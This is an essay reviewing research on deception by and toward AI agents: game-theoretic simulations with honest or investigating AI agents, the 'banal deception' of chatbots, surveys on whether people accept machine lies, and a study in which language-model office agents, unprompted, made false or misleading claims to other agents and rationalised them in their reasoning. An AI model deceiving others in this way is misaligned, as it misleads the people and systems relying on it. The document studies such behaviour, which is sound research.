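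Sarkadi and his co-authors on the 2026 network study conclude from his work on the theory-of-mind arms race that a victim can limit deception by a deeper reasoner only if agents care about nothing but their own payoffs. This seems too strong, because the ℵ mechanism still protected the weaker reasoner in the zero-sum game, where doing well means beating the other player, though it did not deter the opponent.

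In *Self-governing hybrid societies and deception*, Sarkadi (2024) turns to what potential victims can do. He uses public goods games again, this time with agents that have only a limited ability to adapt, to study whether their society can withstand large-scale deceptive attacks. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* summarises his finding that, for cooperation to recover and last, agents must allow for the possibility of deception when deciding how far to trust strangers, which means weakening their truth-default.

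This addresses a weakness of the 2021 model, in which deceivers benefit from trust that their behaviour never reduces. But checking what strangers say takes mental effort, and the sceptical Ivan shows how distrust can go wrong. Still, allowing that a stranger may be lying is a much milder form of distrust than believing the opposite of what they say.

### When honest machines make deception worse

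If deception spreads because it benefits deceivers, one possible response is to add AI agents that never lie. Zhao Song, Sarkadi and The Anh Han tested this in the 2026 network study. They used Deceiver's Game X, a game from *The Triangles of Dishonesty* with three strategies. Deceivers mislead others, truth-tellers are honest but check nothing, and investigators are honest and give up some of their payoff to check what others say.

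The payoffs measure advantage over the other player, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the main experiments they work like rock, paper, scissors:

| Encounter | Winner | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver and truth-teller | Deceiver | 0.10 |
| Investigator and deceiver | Investigator | 0.15 |
| Truth-teller and investigator | Truth-teller | 0.25 |

Truth-tellers beat investigators because both are honest but only investigators lose some of their payoff by checking. As a result, no strategy stays dominant. Deceivers spread among truth-tellers, investigators spread among deceivers, and truth-tellers spread among investigators. The cycle requires deception to reduce an agent's payoff by more than investigation does (0.25) but by less than the gain from fooling an honest agent (0.5). The researchers set this reduction at 0.4. Below that range, deceivers would beat both rivals,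 and above it they would lose to truth-tellers. *When Less is More* (2025), an independent study of a game between senders and receivers of information, also predicts persistent oscillations in an infinite population.

The simulated societies had 900 agents, who played against their neighbours in a network and tended to copy those who did better. Some agents, called "zealots", represented AI agents. They never changed strategy, but others could copy them. On a square lattice, where each agent has four neighbours, making 13% of agents permanent truth-tellers raised deception among the others to 85%. Making 29% permanent investigators raised truth-telling among the others to 66%.

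Song and his co-authors explain that permanent truth-tellers are ideal victims because they are plentiful and honest, don't fight back, and never learn. The payoffs suggest that they also help deceivers indirectly. Truth-tellers do well against investigators, so a permanent supply of them drives out the agents that keep deceivers in check. Permanent investigators, by contrast, make deception unprofitable and give truth-tellers an advantage. A fact-checking program counts as an investigator only if it challenges false claims. If it just publishes accurate information, it is closer to a truth-teller.

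The size of the effect depends on the network:

| Network | Truth-telling zealots | Peak deception | Investigating zealots | Peak truth-telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Everyone connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |
| Scale-free (a few agents have very many links) | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |

Beyond these peaks, adding zealots weakens the response. The researchers argue that this happens because a moderate number of zealots redirects the cycle and keeps one strategy close to extinction, while a larger number stops the cycle and leaves little behaviour to change. They conclude that designers should calibrate the number of AI investigators instead of maximising it.

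In the fully connected society, the apparent decline in truth-telling may have a simpler explanation. The share of zealots and the peak response add up to exactly 100% in both cases (30% and 70%, then 20% and 80%). That would happen if every other agent had already switched and the paper had measured shares of the *whole* population, although its text describes them as shares of the non-zealots. The payoffs also support this explanation, since telling the truth always has a higher payoff than deceiving once investigators exceed 20% of a fully connected society. More investigators would then neither help nor harm, and truth-telling would appear to decline only because fewer ordinary agents were left to count. This can't explain the scale-free network, where the response peaks at 1% or 2%, falls, and rises again near 30%.

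*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) independently supports the broader warning that more policing need not mean more honesty. In its model of defectors who pretend to cooperate, a better chance of identifying them does not necessarily favour cooperation, again because the strategies replace one another in cycles.

The network study can't show whether heavier punishment would work. Song and his co-authors add an "exposure penalty" for deceivers and find that it doesn't stabilise truth-telling. But in the formula they print, with the cost of deception set at 0.4, the penalty reduces the deceiver's loss to an investigator. At a penalty setting of 0.4, for example, the loss falls from 0.15 to 0.09.

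The investigators in these simulations also never make mistakes, and the researchers place them at random. "AI" means only that an agent sticks to its strategy, not that it reasons better. The payoffs reward beating others, so the experiments cover the kind of society in which Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception can become stable. Song and his co-authors did not test whether honest machines would backfire among agents who only want to do well for themselves, and they leave experiments with people to future work.

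## When is machine deception dangerous, when is it acceptable, and who is responsible?

In the simulated societies, agents deceive because they have copied a successful strategy. Sarkadi worries more about machines that would deceive for reasons of their own and outwit both people and other machines. On the HIDE Lab website, he takes fake news as a sign that people are already easy to manipulate with powerful software, and fears that such software may become fully autonomous. He also asks how researchers can model these agents to improve understanding without adding to the danger.

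### Deliberate and banal deception

In "Deceptive AI and Society" (2023), Sarkadi distinguishes two types of deceptive AI. The first would deceive deliberately, as people do, by modelling the target's mind. The second can't do this but still misleads people because of their own biases and the setting in which they use it. In "Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems" (2024), Zhan, Xu and colleagues, including Sarkadi, put chatbots such as ChatGPT in the second type. They argue that language models lack theory of mind and don't understand the consequences of what they produce.

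They call what these systems do "banal deception", a term from the media scholar Simone Natale. *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) uses it for deceptive mechanisms that are part of how a technology normally works, as opposed to lies or malfunctions. For example, a chatbot that writes "I" and chats like a friend invites people to treat it as a person, even if all its answers are accurate.

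Sarkadi's definition of deception requires intention, so the machine in such a case isn't deceiving anyone, but its designer may be. Zhan and colleagues point out that designers can arrange the setting to exploit users' mental shortcuts, and a designer who does so on purpose has the intention that the machine lacks.

Sarkadi's 2023 article describes an "ecosystem" in which people and machines shape business decisions, regulation and markets, and are shaped by them. This implies that regulators would have to examine how a company presents its model and what it gains from users' mistaken beliefs, as well as the model itself. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) want ethical norms for deceptive machines, so that designers' irresponsible specifications don't lead the machines to mislead people unintentionally.

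### Do language models intend to mislead?

Recent agents are hard to fit into either type. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) gave language-model agents an ordinary office job and no instruction to deceive. Each agent manages one employee's calendar and workplace chat at a fictional company, and together the agents must divide up the team's tasks. Alice and Carol must take different tasks, and one of them has to work with Bob. Both have told friends privately that they avoid Bob because of harassment and sexist comments. Their agents can read these messages but are instructed not to reveal them, and another agent keeps asking what the actual obstacle is.

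The researchers ran 140 of these agents on seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download). All but five tried to keep their employee away from Bob:

| What the agent did | Agents (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Made a claim that contradicted what it had read | 41 |
| Made no specific false claim, but presented a true consideration as its real reason | 66 |
| Did not deceive | 28 |

Even the false claims mostly stretched something true, such as Alice's past projects, and only eight were outright inventions.

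The agents misled others when they had a motive. In a variant of the experiment, a colleague asked for Alice's time at 4pm, and Bob then proposed a meeting at the same hour. When Alice wanted to avoid Bob, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used the first appointment as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs. When she didn't mind meeting him, her agent usually offered to move that appointment.

Telling agents to keep the wish to avoid Bob confidential also made them more likely to deceive. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% revealed the wish and 38% did not deceive. With a strong instruction, 1% revealed it and the share that did not deceive fell to 21%.

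It is hard to call agents like these "clueless", because they chose facts for their effect on the listener, much as the car dealer does in McCornack's theory, and their written reasoning includes guesses about other agents' strategies and motives. They decided on their own to deceive, but their goal came from their employee's messages, so they are not quite Sarkadi's autonomous deceivers either.

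Whether the agents intended to deceive is open to dispute. Taraz and colleagues leave intention out of their definition because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of these then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true.

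Sarkadi judges falsehood by the deceiver's own beliefs, so those 12 may no longer have been deceiving anyone about the claim itself when they made it. They still misled the others about why they wanted the task. The 66 agents in the second row can't settle the question, because the researchers applied that label only where the reasoning showed at least implicit signs of awareness of the substitution.

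Telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't help. False claims rose from 28 to 30 per 100 agents, and those made without acknowledgement rose from 9 to 16. All these rates come from one scenario designed to make honesty a disadvantage, so they are weak evidence of how often agents deceive in everyday use.

Other researchers define deception without having to settle whether a machine has intentions. *AI Deception* (2023) defines it as the systematic production of false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs and goals. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. These definitions suit a regulator who wants to prevent harm, since no one has to establish what a machine believes. Sarkadi's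 definition suits someone who wants to predict a deceiver's next move, because an agent with a goal may try another way to achieve it when the first is blocked.

### The case for helpful lies

Sarkadi does not want to ban all machine deception. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, the 2025 version of the ChatGPT study, he and his co-authors look forward to machines that can use "genuine" deception for people's benefit.

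Sarkadi and colleagues take part of the argument from Cristiano Castelfranchi, who predicted more than 20 years ago that computers would necessarily deceive people and one another. He distinguished agents that deceive on behalf of the person they represent, agents that deceive autonomously, and agents that deceive their own user. He did not expect all such deception to be malicious, since an agent might deceive to achieve a goal that also benefits people.

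Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue that a machine should judge a deception by its consequences and by the social norms of the situation. To do this, it must be able to tell helpful goals from malicious ones. A flat rule against deception ignores context. Sarkadi and colleagues add that such a rule may also miss some deceptions, because a deceiver can rely on the target's faulty reasoning, a tactic that even Kant, who thought lying always wrong, would have allowed.

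Their example is an advertiser who knows that many people think a quarter is more than a third, and designs an offer around that belief. They suggest this may be ethically defensible. But it is a weak example of helpful deception, because the seller gains and the customer gets a worse deal.

Sarkadi and colleagues have better evidence in experiments by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which bots that hid that they were bots got people to cooperate more than bots that disclosed it. But the benefit depended on people not knowing, and Sarkadi and colleagues also cite evidence that lies told to help someone increase trust in the liar's benevolence but damage trust in the liar's integrity. If a care robot lies to comfort its patients, they have reason to think it is kind, but also reason to doubt it when it brings good news.

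A machine that lies for others still has to decide whom to protect, as the office experiment shows. Protecting Alice from Bob, who harasses women, is a very sympathetic motive for deception, but it pushes Carol towards him. In some runs, the two women had already discussed their shared wish to avoid Bob. Alice's agent read that conversation and then wrote to Carol in 105 of these runs, and in 26 it urged Carol's side to take the task with Bob without offering any support. Some agents reasoned that protecting Alice was their only duty.

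The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* takes a much stricter line, arguing that regulators should by default treat any system capable of deception as "high-risk" or "unacceptable-risk", and the second category means a ban. Judging by the office experiment, this rule could cover most capable language models, including those that people use for harmless purposes. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre is closer to Sarkadi, noting that honesty can conflict with helpfulness and harmlessness, so deceit is sometimes desirable.

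### Would people let a machine lie for them?

If machines should follow the norms that people apply to deception, researchers need to know what those norms are. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad surveyed 424 people in the United States after preregistering their analysis plan. Each participant read five stories about a deceiver at work: a manager's secretary, a company's marketing expert, a client's lawyer, a drug company's spokesperson and a government's spokesperson.

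The deceiver was a person for some participants and a machine for others. The deceiver either deceived someone else for the participant's benefit, deceived the participant for someone else's benefit, or deceived one stranger to benefit another. Participants then gave ratings from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each rating changed with the kind of deceiver and with two of the participant's own traits, which participants also rated from 0 to 10. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

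| Rating | Machine instead of human | One point more religious | One point higher social status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving is permissible | +0.02 | +0.21* | +0.27* |
| Using the deceiver is permissible | +0.04 | +0.28* | +0.17* |
| Trust in the deceiver | −0.01 | +0.37* | +0.21* |
| Willingness to buy the service | +0.03 | +0.31* | +0.16* |
| Responsibility of the beneficiary | −0.53* | +0.37* | +0.11 |
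| Responsibility of the deceiver | −0.30 | +0.24* | +0.02 |
| Responsibility of the AI's makers | not applicable | +0.38* | +0.09 |

People judged deception by a machine almost exactly as they judged it by a person. For the first four ratings, the margins of error allow a difference of at most about half a point between the two. Who benefited and who was deceived also made no significant difference, which is surprising because one might expect people to object more when they are the victim.

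The exception is the responsibility participants assigned to whoever benefits from the deception, which was about half a point lower when the deceiver was a machine. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that participants excused the machine because people had designed it to deceive. But the deceiver's own responsibility did not fall significantly, so the clearer result is that participants partly excused the people who benefit, possibly because those who read about machines could also blame the makers.

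More religious participants found deception more acceptable and trusted deceivers more, but also held everyone more responsible. These results need caution because some people may have chosen higher numbers for every question. Sarkadi and colleagues also write that conservatives trusted deceivers more, but their regression shows no significant effect (−0.04). Conservatives did assign more responsibility to the deceiver.

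The sample is a serious weakness. The researchers recruited 810 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 424 who finished and passed the attention checks. This group had an average age of 33 and leaned religious and conservative, and the researchers warn that it doesn't represent the country. The analysis also combines the five jobs, so it can't show whether people accept a misleading lawyer more readily than a misleading drug company.

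### Do people think a robot can lie?

An earlier experiment, Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), tested more directly whether people see intention in a deceptive machine. Kneer recruited 399 Americans on the same website and kept 333. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either a person or a robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. His statement is false in one version and accidentally true in the other, because she has just gone out.

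When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken lied, whether he was human or robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% still called the human a liar and 64% called the robot one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sarkadi's 2018 definition of lying would exclude this case because it requires the statement to be false. Roughly three-quarters or more of participants saw an intention to deceive in every version, though when the statement was true they attributed it to the human more often than to the robot. They blamed the human and the robot equally.

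Kneer concludes that what matters in practice is how ordinary people understand robots' minds, whatever philosophers think a robot can intend. However, the story itself states what Ken "knows" and "thinks". The result therefore shows that people will apply the idea of lying to a machine once they have been told about its beliefs, but it does not show that they would attribute those beliefs to a real machine.

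Kneer also worries that if people blame robots for lying, they may put too little blame on the humans who use them. Sarkadi and colleagues' result for beneficiaries fits that worry. If it holds up, a company could escape some of the blame for a misleading advert by leaving the advert to software.

People disapprove of some kinds of robot deception more than others. In an experiment reported in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 498 people read about a robot that lied, a robot that concealed an ability, or a robot that seemed to have a feeling or ability it lacked. They approved least of the concealed ability, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*. Neither Kneer nor Sarkadi and colleagues tested deception in which a machine misleads people about itself.

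### Whom do ChatGPT users blame?

To study banal deception, Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States about their experiences with it and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. Everyone in the survey had already reported receiving deceptive responses, so the results can't show how common such responses are.

Users complained most often about oversimplification (54%), followed by outdated information (47% in the chart, but 42% in the text), factual errors (40%), misleading implications (27%) and fabricated stories (16%). Half had encountered the problem while doing research. Interviewees found partly correct answers especially hard to spot. One had asked for leading figures in marketing and received a list that mixed real and invented people.

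People would ordinarily call most of these mistakes. Natale's idea fits them awkwardly because he developed it to describe something other than faults. One interviewee also resisted the word: "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

After getting bad answers from ChatGPT, 54% of survey respondents carried on as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Only 9% always checked its answers. Four interviewees lost trust in ChatGPT, while a few came to trust it more as they discovered what it was good for.

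Half the survey respondents held ChatGPT's designers responsible, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. Those who encountered deceptive answers very often were more likely to blame the designers, while those who rarely did tended to blame the company. The abstract also reports an effect of education, but the statistical results don't include one.

The interviewees could name more than one responsible party. Eight named the developers, five the company running the service and four the users. Only one blamed ChatGPT alone, and nine said it was not conscious and so did not deceive intentionally. Kneer's participants, who had read what the robot was thinking, were much more willing to attribute intention to it.

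All but one interviewee wanted laws or regulation, and six favoured checks by a third party, though one wondered who would oversee the third party. Zhan and colleagues recommend teaching people about the limits of chatbots and adding confidence scores, sources and prompts to check facts. They did not test whether these measures would help, and their interviewees described versions of ChatGPT that are now more than two years old.
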